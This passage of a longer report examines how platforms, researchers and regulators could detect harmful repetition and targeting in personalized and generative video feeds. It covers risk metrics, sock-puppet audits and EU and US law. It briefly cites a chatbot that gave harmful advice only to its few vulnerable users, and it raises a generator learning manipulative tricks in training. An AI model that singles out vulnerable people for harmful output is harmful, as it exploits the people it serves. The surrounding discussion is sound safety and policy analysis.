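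The experiment would need strict safeguards. Participants should be adults who know that the feed may be made for them and may affect their mood, even if they don't learn which group they are in until the end. The generator should still have to pass ordinary content checks. An independent board should be able to see weekly results and stop the experiment. Anyone whose mood or eating got much worse should leave the feed at once and be offered help.

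Researchers should not give people with a history of eating disorders or self-harm a feed that might concentrate on their vulnerabilities, but excluding them would leave out the people for whom the question matters most. Researchers could instead randomly assign half of these people to see fewer dieting or self-harm videos in their existing feeds, much as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile posts. That would measure the effect of repeated exposure without giving anyone more of it.

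## Can a platform detect harmful sequences and targeting?

A platform can measure what its feed delivers without waiting for a long experiment. It can count how many similar videos each viewer gets, and use invented profiles to test whether the feed treats some kinds of viewer worse than others. Working out which real viewers the feed is harming is much harder. On a large platform, even a detector that seemed very accurate could be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

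### Limits on repeated videos

YouTube's limits on repeated recommendations to teenagers began with three categories on body image and aggression and now cover six, according to its *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*. The newer categories are unrealistic or bad financial advice, delinquency and other negative behaviour, and videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others. YouTube's account gives no figure for how many such videos a teenager can still get or how much the limits have reduced repetition.

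TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021) described tests of ways to avoid showing runs of similar videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. TikTok's recommender already avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. That rule is easy to enforce because software can identify a sound exactly, but it has to estimate whether two videos are both about sadness.

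TikTok now calls this method dispersion, but has published little evidence that it works. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. It rated the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so the number of removals isn't evidence that dispersion reduces repetition. A more useful figure would be the share of teenagers whose last 100 videos included more than, say, ten about dieting, with and without dispersion.

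On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced this risk adequately (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission thinks TikTok's efforts to diversify recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok called several of the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic 'Rabbit Holes'* reported, and it can still respond before a final decision. The Commission's view is consistent with Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), in which French teenage test accounts that signalled an interest in sadness were getting depressive videos within an hour.

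TikTok clearly has the skills to measure whether dispersion works. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) analysed company documents released in American lawsuits, most of them chosen to support the plaintiffs' case. The documents show that TikTok had run randomized tests of its screen-time tools, and that its leadership would accept at most a 5% fall in time spent among groups such as minors and heavy users. A company that set the same ceiling for limits on repetition might reject the limits that worked best.

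### Scoring whole trajectories

To measure repetition, a platform can give each viewer's whole trajectory a score. Suppose a classifier marks each video c = 1 if it belongs to a risky theme, such as dieting, and c = 0 otherwise. If viewer i watches T videos, the risky share of that viewer's feed is

hᵢ = (cᵢ₁ + cᵢ₂ + … + cᵢT) / T

The average of h across all viewers can be misleading. If 990 of 1,000 viewers get 1% dieting videos and the other ten get 60%, the average is 1.59%. If the platform then cuts the share for the 990 to 0.4%, the average falls by more than a third, to just under 1%, but the ten viewers with the most extreme feeds still get 60%.

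A better measure is the average among the viewers with the highest shares. In the example, the average for the top 1% is 60% both before and after the change. Financial analysts use the same idea, called conditional value at risk, to describe how bad the worst losses are.

The training penalty for the worst feeds, described earlier, uses this measure. Singh and colleagues developed the method, and Stray and colleagues discuss it. The system calculates h for each trajectory in a batch and applies the penalty only to those above the cutoff for the highest few per cent. The platform needs a complete record of what each viewer watched and a reasonably good classifier for the theme.

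*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tested similar training on ad recommendation. The risk-constrained systems earned a lower average reward than ordinary ones but did better in their worst cases. The reward was the number of clicks along a user's trajectory, so a "worst case" was a user who rarely clicked. The experiment supports the mathematics, but a platform that used clicks in this way would only reduce its risk of low engagement, which would not protect viewers from harm.

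The share h also ignores order. If someone watches 400 videos and 40 are about dieting, h is 10% whether the 40 are evenly spaced or all in a row. The highest dieting share in any 50 consecutive videos does distinguish the two cases, because it is 10% with even spacing and 80% with a single run. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes more generally that the value of a sequence can depend on how its items relate, so a platform may need several such measures.

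These measures all track exposure rather than harm. The 1% of viewers who see the most dieting videos will include people with eating disorders, but also dietitians, wrestlers and people who are happily losing weight on a doctor's advice.

### Setting a limit on unwanted videos

A platform could instead rely on viewers' own objections. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called conformal risk control to keep the average share of unwanted recommendations below a chosen limit. A video counts as unwanted if the viewer flags it, for example by pressing "Do not recommend".

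1. A model scores how well each candidate video suits the viewer, and the system drops every video that scores below a threshold, λ.
2. Using past data from n viewers, the platform works out what share of the remaining recommendations each viewer flagged. The average of these shares is R̂(λ).
3. The platform chooses the lowest threshold for which n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With data from 999 viewers and a limit of 2%, the past average has to be about 1.9% or less. The gap allows for having only a sample of viewers. With 49 viewers, the gap would be the full 2%, so the platform would need a threshold at which nobody in the sample had flagged anything.

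The guarantee holds regardless of the scoring model's quality, as long as new viewers resemble those in the past data. With a poor model, the system has to drop more videos. The method also works with an existing recommender without retraining it.

De Toni and colleagues tested it on a month of real Kuaishou data from 2022. Before the final filtering, they had 7,601 users who had each flagged at least one video, and 60% of these flagged no more than one in 1,000. In the top 20 recommendations, the method met or beat its targets with all four scoring models. But dropping videos left some viewers with very short lists. The researchers therefore tried filling the gaps with videos that the viewer had already watched without flagging, which preserved more of the ranking quality. (They had to leave out videos the viewer had skipped the first time, because people flagged some of those on a second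 showing and the limit no longer held.)

Filling a feed with repeats is a poor way to address repetition. A generator could make plenty of new replacements, but no viewer would have seen them before, so the platform would have less reason to think they were safe.

The guarantee also covers only the average viewer. A 2% limit would allow 98 viewers in 100 to get no unwanted videos and the other two to get only unwanted ones. A platform could fix this by scoring each viewer 1 for getting more than ten dieting videos in a day and 0 otherwise. The same formula would then limit the share of viewers who get more than ten, provided that a stricter threshold never adds dieting videos. De Toni and colleagues didn't test this version. Kuaishou retrains its recommender continuously on fresh data, so it would have to recalculate the threshold often.

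Counting dieting videos instead of flags would also cover people who don't flag what harms them.

### Estimating what would have happened without the feed

To call a feed harmful, a platform has to compare what happened to a viewer with what would have happened otherwise. For viewer i, the effect is

effectᵢ = Yᵢ(feed) − Yᵢ(baseline)

where Y could be mood, or interest in dieting, and the baseline could be a feed with less personalization. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm to an individual through this kind of comparison, because a policy that is best on average may still be worse for some people. The difficulty is that nobody can watch both feeds at once, so the platform observes only one of the two values.

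A randomized test solves most of the problem of detecting harm to a large group. The platform gives some viewers the baseline feed for several months and compares the groups. But even a perfect test can't show how many individuals the feed harmed. Suppose 12% of viewers with the personalized feed report low mood, compared with 10% of viewers with the baseline feed. The personalized feed might have harmed 2% of people and helped nobody, or harmed 12% and helped a different 10%. The second case is far more worrying, but the survey results would be the same.

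A model can predict the missing value. The platform trains it on the histories of viewers who had a variety of feeds, so that it learns how tastes change in response to what people see. The platform then uses the model to simulate the baseline feed from a viewer's early history, and compares the result with what the viewer now seems to want. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues described earlier, a model of this kind ranked two recommenders correctly but gave one of them more than double its true score. That error occurred even with simulated users, whose true tastes the researchers could look up. Such models may be good enough to help a company choose between versions of a feed, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a particular person has been harmed.

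Platforms could at least publish the group comparisons. Two European civil-society organizations, Liberties and EPD, reviewed risk reports with a focus on civic debate and found no counterfactual analysis and no measures of how varied people's exposure was.

### Changing one trait of a test profile

Targeting is easier to test than harm because engineers can change one trait and hold everything else constant. They run two copies of an invented profile, identical except for that trait, through the same version of the system. With Kuaishou's recommender, for example, the trait could be age, gender or region.

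The system's output varies by chance, so testers need to run each profile many times. Suppose two profiles differ only in that one has recently watched ten videos about being in debt. In 1,000 runs for each profile, the system makes 60 ads for high-interest loans for the one with the debt videos and 20 for the other. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the testers can conclude that the system is using signs of debt to target loans. They would still have to decide whether this is wrong, since ads for free debt advice could show the same pattern.

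This test could catch behaviour that random checks would miss. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, gave harmful advice only to its few vulnerable users. Keeping the request the same while changing the details that showed those users were vulnerable would have exposed the difference. But testers have to think of the right trait to vary, and a system may respond to a combination of traits that nobody tries.

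A test that changes only one field of a profile can also understate targeting. If a tester changes the age from 15 to 40 but leaves a history full of homework videos, the system may still treat the viewer as a teenager. Changing the history as well makes the profile more realistic, but makes it less clear which change affected the videos.

Testing a whole trajectory is harder still, because the feed reacts to what the viewer does. Testers have to write rules for how the simulated viewer responds, such as how long it lingers on sad videos, and the results depend on those rules. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) studies recommenders in this way. A platform could base the rules on the behaviour of real viewers, but the test would still measure only what the feed delivers to a simulated viewer, without showing how it affects real people.

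### What a generator could record

A generative feed makes these measurements harder because two viewers may never see the same video. It also creates records that an ordinary feed lacks. Cheng and colleagues' system, for example, produces semantic IDs, scripts and reward scores. Their paper doesn't describe Kuaishou using these records to look for harm, but the design suggests that a platform could.

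| Record | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic ID | Counting similar videos and comparing viewers, even when no two videos match | The codes have no ready-made human labels |
| Script | Searching for claims or emotional appeals before making the video | The finished video may differ from the script |
| Reward scores | Finding themes that earn unusually high rewards from certain viewers | People may simply enjoy those themes |

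Forty generated dieting clips could have different actors, kitchens and recipes but nearly the same content codes, so a platform could use the codes to calculate what share of each viewer's videos is risky. Human reviewers would first have to label a sample of videos for each common code to find out which codes usually indicate dieting. They would have to repeat some of that work whenever engineers retrained the codes, because the same code might then mean something else.

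A company that stores video could easily store the codes. If 400 million people each watched 180 clips a day, three codes per clip would come to about 350 gigabytes a day. Viewer identifiers, times and scripts would add much more, but a platform could keep only a sample of the scripts.

The log should record both the interest the system predicted and the video the viewer got, because Kuaishou serves the nearest stored match when it has no exact one. Comparing the two would help engineers trace a problem. If a viewer's predicted interests were varied but the videos were all about dieting, the stock of stored videos would be too narrow. If the predictions themselves had narrowed, engineers should check the recommender.

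Kuaishou's recommender also keeps up to 512 candidate interests for each request. Saving some of the highest-scoring ones it rejects would show how much engagement the platform would give up by changing the subject. After ten dieting videos in an hour, a gardening video might have a predicted score only slightly lower than another dieting video. A company that kept choosing dieting in such cases could not easily argue that variety would reduce engagement too much.

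Reward scores could give early warning of steering like that in the invented crash-video example, because the woman's scores for those videos would rise as she grew worried. But her scores for guitar lessons would also rise if she were learning to enjoy them, so a platform can use the log to find cases to investigate, but not to decide which are harmful.

### A million flags

Suppose a platform with 100 million viewers combined all these signals into a detector for viewers harmed by its feed. The feed is harming 0.1% of viewers, or 100,000 people. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

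| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Not harmed | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Total | 1,094,000 | 98,906,000 | 100,000,000 |

The detector flags about 1.09 million people, and fewer than 9% of them are being harmed. Unharmed viewers outnumber harmed ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% false alarm rate produces far more flags than the real cases do. For half of the flags to be right, that rate would have to fall to slightly under 0.1%.

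Running the detector repeatedly could wrongly flag more viewers. If it checked everyone weekly and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 41% of unharmed viewers at least once in a year. In practice, it would tend to repeat its mistakes on the same people, so it would wrongly flag fewer people overall, but some, such as a keen runner, might be flagged every week.

A second check can help a lot if it uses different information. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 90,250 harmed viewers and 9,990 others would still be flagged, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But if both checks relied on viewing history, both would probably flag the runner. A short questionnaire would be more independent, although many people wouldn't answer it.

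These numbers depend on the platform knowing its detector's accuracy, which would require a reliable way to establish who had been harmed. Internal TikTok documents cited by Chapman and Steinberg labelled six or more hours a day, the 99th percentile, as "objective harmful usage". A cutoff at the 99th percentile picks out about 1% of users by definition, however many people the feed harms. It would also miss someone who spends twenty minutes a day on videos about self-harm. To measure accuracy properly, the platform would have to interview a random sample of viewers, including people the detector had not flagged. If one in 1,000 viewers were harmed, 10,000 interviews would find only about ten harmed people.

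### Responding to an uncertain flag

A flagged viewer's 9% chance of harm is about 90 times the rate in the whole population, so the flag is still informative. The detector flags about 10.5 unharmed viewers for each harmed one, so acting on a flag is worthwhile if the benefit to a harmed viewer is more than 10.5 times the burden on an unharmed one.

Replacing a few dieting clips with other videos easily passes that test, because the runner would hardly notice and the change might interrupt a harmful sequence for someone who is ill. Turning off autoplay for the evening might pass too. Locking an account, or telling a parent that their child may have an eating disorder, would usually fail, because it would upset around a million people who were not being harmed. The platform should reserve such steps for cases with much stronger evidence, such as when a viewer has typed that they intend to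 hurt themselves.

Limiting repetition for everyone, such as to three dieting videos in any 50, avoids the need to flag individuals, but it affects all 100 million viewers rather than only the 1.09 million who would be flagged. A sensible compromise, particularly for adults, would be a loose general limit that viewers can change and a tighter one for viewers who are flagged.

### The privacy cost

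To detect that a feed is exploiting someone's illness, a platform has to guess at the illness, and that guess is sensitive information even when it is wrong. A list of 1.09 million people with suspected eating disorders would be valuable to advertisers of diet products and dangerous if it leaked. A message offering help could also reveal the suspicion to anyone who shares the phone.

Platforms already make guesses of this kind about age. The TikTok documents include average viewing times for users the company predicted were under 15. Such a prediction can help protect a child whose account gives a false age, but it can also help a company work out how to keep children watching. The same would be true of a vulnerability score, which would probably be very useful to a recommender trained to increase engagement. So the platform would have to keep the score out of ranking and advertising, except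 to reduce exposure.

The methods described above require very different amounts of viewer data. Test profiles written from scratch use no real viewer's data. A limit on repetition needs only a short-lived count for each theme, which the phone could store. Measuring the most extreme feeds requires each viewer's risky share, but the platform can delete the names before anyone analyses the figures. Estimating how the feed has changed a particular person requires months of history and produces some of the least reliable results. Platforms therefore have good reason to start with repetition limits and test profiles. Keeping every semantic ID indefinitely would be hard to justify, since a long list of these codes could reveal almost as much as the viewing history.

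### Harm or a new interest?

Even with complete records, a platform might not be able to distinguish harm from a freely changed interest. A woman training for a marathon and a woman becoming ill might both go from watching two weight-loss videos a week to watching twenty a day.

Knowing how each video reached the viewer helps a platform judge whether an interest came from the viewer or the feed. The model by Chee and colleagues distinguishes items a user accepts from the recommender from items the user finds independently, and a platform could do the same in its logs. If someone searches for marathon plans and follows three running coaches, the interest is probably theirs. There is more reason to suspect the feed of creating an interest in weight loss if the viewer never searched for it and the feed supplied all twenty videos.

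A platform could also reduce a theme for a week in a random sample of feeds and see who searches for it. Someone who searches for guitar lessons when fewer appear clearly wants them. But a person with an eating disorder may search for dieting videos too, so the test can show that someone strongly wants a theme, but not that the theme is good for them.

Watch time is weak evidence of what people want. In the Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues analysed, people watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as of those they didn't, and the platform showed roughly 8% of the users a video they had already flagged. The European Commission similarly objects that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than a viewer's explicit choice to see less of something.

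The simplest remedy is for the app to ask viewers, after an unusual run of weight-loss videos, whether they want more, the same or fewer. A viewer could dismiss a false alarm with one tap, and nobody would have to guess whether the viewer is ill. Some people who are ill would ask for more, and an adult's answer should usually count even then, though the general limit could stay in place. For everyone else, the question would help only if the recommender gave the answer priority over watch time. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on such explicit preferences and possibly to stop using viewing time as a signal.

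## Can outsiders check a feed that nobody else sees?

A platform's own logs are the best record of what its feed does, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers and regulators have still studied TikTok's feed without access to its code. They could do much the same with a personalized generative feed by comparing the kinds of video that different viewers get, even if no two viewers get the same video. This would take more work, and several of the laws that might help are hard to apply to a video with only one viewer.

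### Three ways to study a feed from outside

Many researchers use automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. They program each account to behave like a certain kind of viewer and record what the platform shows it. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained thousands of these accounts to test whether YouTube recommended extreme political videos. Test accounts give researchers a lot of control, but they don't belong to real viewers.

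Other researchers ask real people to donate their data. EU law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and in one project 347 TikTok users passed theirs on. A second team found in the same data that personalization accounted for 30% to 50% of the videos. Donated data show what real viewers watched, but few people volunteer. If a feed harmed one viewer in 1,000, a random sample of 347 viewers would have a 71% chance of including nobody who was harmed.

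The law can also force a company to supply data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from very large platforms to study certain risks to society. The Act also entitles researchers to public data, but companies have been slow to comply. In October 2025 the European Commission flagged TikTok and Meta for making public data hard to get, according to Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026). Two months later the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, against X, partly for failures over researcher access and its advertising archive. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* put the fine at £104 million.

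### How AutoLike steers a TikTok account

AutoLike is a program that runs a test account on a real Android phone. The auditor chooses a topic, such as mental health, and a tone, such as sad. The program then repeats the same steps for each video in TikTok's feed:

1. It copies the video's share link, and a server downloads the video and its caption.
2. One model transcribes the sound. Another scores the combined text from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the topic and how negative it is.
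3. The program reacts to the video, for example by liking or skipping it, and swipes to the next.

In the full design, the program learns by trial and error which reactions work best. Its reward is 1 − d/√2, where d is the distance between the next video's two scores and the target. If the target is (1, 1) and the next video scores 0.6 for topic and 0.8 for negativity, d is about 0.45 and the reward is about 0.68.

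Le and colleagues didn't use this learning method in their live tests because it would have needed thousands of videos for each topic. At 30 seconds per video, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts because it suspected a bot or too much use. Instead, the program followed a fixed rule, liking every video that scored above a threshold and skipping the rest. It went through at least 100 videos and continued until it had liked four of the last ten. It then skipped another 50 to see whether TikTok kept sending similar ones.

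The researchers first tested the scoring on nine topics, using about 1,200 videos from 24 hashtags. It worked well for mental health and discrimination, but it labelled many eating-disorder videos as mental health and did poorly on self-harm. A manual check of 126 videos found that it identified mental health videos with 81% accuracy and tone with 78%.

They then ran eight live experiments, including a control that scrolled without liking anything. The pets account got about three times as many videos on its topic as the control, and the sports account about twice as many. An account that liked sad videos on any subject got no more of them than the control, which suggests that TikTok personalizes by topic more than by tone. Accounts that liked sad videos about cats, pets, weather or mental health generally got 1.5 to 2 times as many matching videos as the control. For sad mental health videos,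 the figure was twice the control's when the program stopped liking videos and three times the control's by the end of the run, even though the program had skipped every video in between.

That last result is worrying because it suggests that skipping such videos may not be enough to get rid of them. But each experiment was a single run, so chance could explain some of the differences. The experiments also used the same scores to choose which videos to like and which to count as matches, so a scoring mistake would affect both.

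### What changes when the videos are generated

AutoLike depends on share links and captions, and a video made for one viewer might have neither. In the manual check, the model's accuracy on topic fell from 81% to 66% when it had only the audio transcript, and its accuracy on tone fell to 62%. Auditors could record the phone's screen and use a model that analyses images, but that would cost more.

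A test account would also receive videos that no real person gets. On TikTok, an auditor who finds a harmful video can usually see how many people have watched it. A personalized generative feed might make the video only because the test account had liked 40 sad ones, and the company could reply that no human behaves like that. This objection is fair when the evidence is a single shocking clip, but much weaker if the auditor models the account's behaviour on data donated by real viewers, repeats each test many times and reports how often the system produces such videos.

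Repeating tests also matters because platforms often give different users different versions of the system, and an auditor with one account cannot tell which version it is getting. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that an internal TikTok review found the company had withheld from about 10% of its users, as a control group, changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

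Donated data would be less useful if they only linked to videos the platform had since deleted. The company would have to include the videos themselves, or at least the prompts and semantic IDs behind them. Vetted researchers could request the same records for a large sample of viewers, which would be the best way to compare feeds with no videos in common. But researchers can only get what the company has kept, and the company can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

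Public advertising archives would have the opposite problem of too many videos. If an archive held 10 million generated variants and 1,000 of them made a false health claim, a researcher who watched 1,000 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. The archive would be far more useful if it grouped the variants by advertiser, product and claim, and showed which groups of people received each kind.

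### Which laws would apply

The table covers the main European and American rules. Some apply to individual items, some to the design of the system and some to its effects on people.

| Rule | Status | What it applies to | Videos made for one viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act: risk duties | In force | Design and effects | Covered on large platforms, doubtful in a separate app |
| Digital Services Act: feed without profiling | In force | Design | Same, and viewers must choose it |
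| Digital Services Act: advertising archive | In force | Items | Ads only |
| Digital Services Act: researcher access | In force | Data about design and effects | Covered on large platforms, if the records exist |
| AI Act: manipulation and exploitation | In force | Technique and effects | Covered if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Mainly design | Probably covered |
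| California's SB 976 | Under appeal | Design, for minors | Possibly not covered |
| American design lawsuits | Continuing | Design and effects on the plaintiff | Probably covered |
| Section 230 immunity | In force, scope disputed | Who created the item | Probably no immunity |

### The Digital Services Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their design creates, including risks to health and to minors. They must do this every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in February that officials enforcing the Act were "not looking at individual content" (TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*).

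A personalized generative feed inside Instagram would therefore need a risk assessment before launch. A separate app that only makes private videos for each viewer might not count as an online platform, however many people use it. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and makes it available to the public at their request. Vibes, where users publish their clips, fits that definition much better.

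Large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which would rule out fitting videos to the viewer's history. But only 0.2% of TikTok users choose that version, according to a European official quoted in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*.

The Act requires an archive of ads that shows each ad, who paid for it, whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups and how many people it reached. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who could have seen the ad. That protects viewers' privacy, but a platform would have to alter any ad that included the viewer's face or leave it out of the archive, so the public might never see the most personal ads as they appeared.

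The Commission has begun to enforce the risk duties against feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender breach the Act. In July it reached a similar preliminary view on Facebook and Instagram, as Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reported. The November case against TikTok's feed, described earlier, was the first to challenge a large platform's engagement-based recommender directly. If the Commission confirms these preliminary findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok had not paid any fine under the Act by November.

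The November case is the best evidence that a determined outsider can check for harmful sequences. Officials told reporters that investigators had deliberately chosen videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and obtained internal documents. The officials said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. Martin also reports that they concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The officials keep their test methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming the tests, which also prevents other researchers from checking the methods.

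Few outsiders have such powers, and even the Commission spent two and a half years developing its methods. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames part of the delay on the Act's reliance on platforms' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove that a company has broken rather vague duties. For example, Isola points out that TikTok's report gives a single set of risk ratings to a broad category that includes long sessions, dangerous challenges and repetitive feeds, and includes little about what users see after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme. Dittmer, an Amnesty International researcher, wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. This requirement would suit a generative feed particularly well, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

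### The AI Act and the proposed laws

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. One is using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The other is exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

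These bans come closest to addressing the critics' worry about content generated for one person. They protect individuals as well as groups, and the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. A regulator also doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. But the first ban covers only subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, so a company could argue that its generator learned a trick in training and nobody designed it. The second ban has no such condition, so it better fits a system like Williams and colleagues' chatbot, but it applies only if the victims' weakness is one of those listed, and an unusual obsession probably isn't.

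A breach would be hard to prove in either case, because a regulator would have as much trouble as a platform showing how the feed had changed a particular person. The preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself, so an effective ad made for one viewer would not automatically be illegal.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would avoid some of these problems. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, breaking its rules on addictive design would be unfair in itself, so authorities would not have to show that the design was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. That helps with personalized feeds, because the average consumer never sees what one particular viewer gets. Society for Computers and Law's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that the proposal also contains safeguards against personalization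 that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal is consumer law and would cover streaming services and games as well as social media, so a company could not avoid it simply by making the videos itself.

Its main remedy for addictive features is weak, however. Users could turn off infinite scrolling, but it would be on by default. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. TikTok's 0.2% figure suggests van Sparrentak is right to doubt that many people would use the switch. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, is stricter for children. Platforms could not recommend content to them based solely on engagement signals, but it is unclear whether making a video for a child would count as recommending it. Parliament and the member states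 still have to agree on both laws.

### American rules on feeds for minors

In the United States, states have led the regulation of personalized feeds. California's SB 976 restricts these feeds and timed notifications for minors unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged it, arguing that their feeds are a form of speech. On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block it and compared the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies have appealed. In November they also sued over a California law that keeps under-16s away from "addictive features", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

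SB 976 may not cover some generated feeds. As enacted in 2024, it defines an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritizes media "generated or shared by users". A feed of clips that users had prompted would meet that definition, but a feed of videos that the platform prompted and made itself might not. New York's law on addictive feeds has similar wording. Lawmakers could fix this by deleting a few words, but the companies might then have a stronger free-speech argument, because they would be defending their own videos and not just the order of other people's posts. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts: Part Deux*, a law firm's note on the ruling, is less favourable to the companies and warns that features which generate new material may lose protection both as speech and as a neutral service.

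### Lawsuits over design

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts, so plaintiffs now often sue over the platforms' design instead.

Lawsuits over platforms' own conduct have begun to succeed. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The highest court in Massachusetts unanimously allowed a case to continue because it concerned Meta's own conduct, including a design that allegedly exploited children's developmental vulnerabilities (*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t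 Need to Repeal Section 230*). In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, ruled that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, on the blog Techdirt, argues that this removes the law's main benefit, ending weak cases early and cheaply.

A company that generated its own videos would find these cases harder to defend, because Meta's argument in Los Angeles works only if other people made the content. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the feed caused the harm, and would probably need the company's logs to do it. A court can order the company to hand those over, so a lawsuit is a way for outsiders to inspect a feed.

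### Who is liable for a video the platform made?

Section 230 protects a service only for information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In a case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a flat-sharing site had immunity for what users typed into an open text box, but not for search tools it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children.

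The argument for immunity is that a generator only processes what other people supply. Others provide its training data, a user writes the prompt, and the model predicts a likely result, a bit like a search engine completing a phrase. Courts have protected automatic search suggestions on similar grounds. Some have also protected "content neutral" algorithms, and Fortune (2025) describes how AI companies might use those rulings. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) warns that denying immunity in every case could drive smaller companies out of the market. It also argues that blaming a company seems unfair when a user has deliberately got around reasonable safeguards.

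The argument against immunity starts from the text of Section 230. If the company's model wrote the script and made the video, the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said that it will not be a defence for content that ChatGPT creates. Reason also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that immunity for AI output could leave a victim with nobody to sue. The victim of an ordinary post can at least sue the user who wrote it.

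The case against immunity is much stronger for a personalized generative feed, because nobody typed a prompt or tried to get around a safeguard. The company could argue that the viewer supplied the viewing history, but a history of watching weight-loss clips contains no false claim about a diet pill, so if the video makes that claim, it must have come from somewhere else.

Advertising is more complicated, since the false claim may come from the advertiser. The closest case so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, which concerned fraudulent Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. In March 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because Meta's AI tools had allegedly generated images and text in the ads. Meta kept its immunity in a similar case, *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained mainly that its algorithm had amplified the ads (*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements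 to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). The outcome therefore depended on whether Meta was accused mainly of helping to create the ads or of promoting them. But *Bouck* is limited as a precedent because, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes, the court had only assumed that the allegations were true, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts. The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the plaintiffs' claims.

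Courts disagree about whether platforms are immune from liability for the content they recommend. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* contrasts a 2019 appeals ruling that protected Facebook's recommendations with a 2024 ruling, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that did not protect TikTok for recommending a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Under *Anderson*'s reasoning, a platform that both made and recommended such a video would be very unlikely to have immunity.

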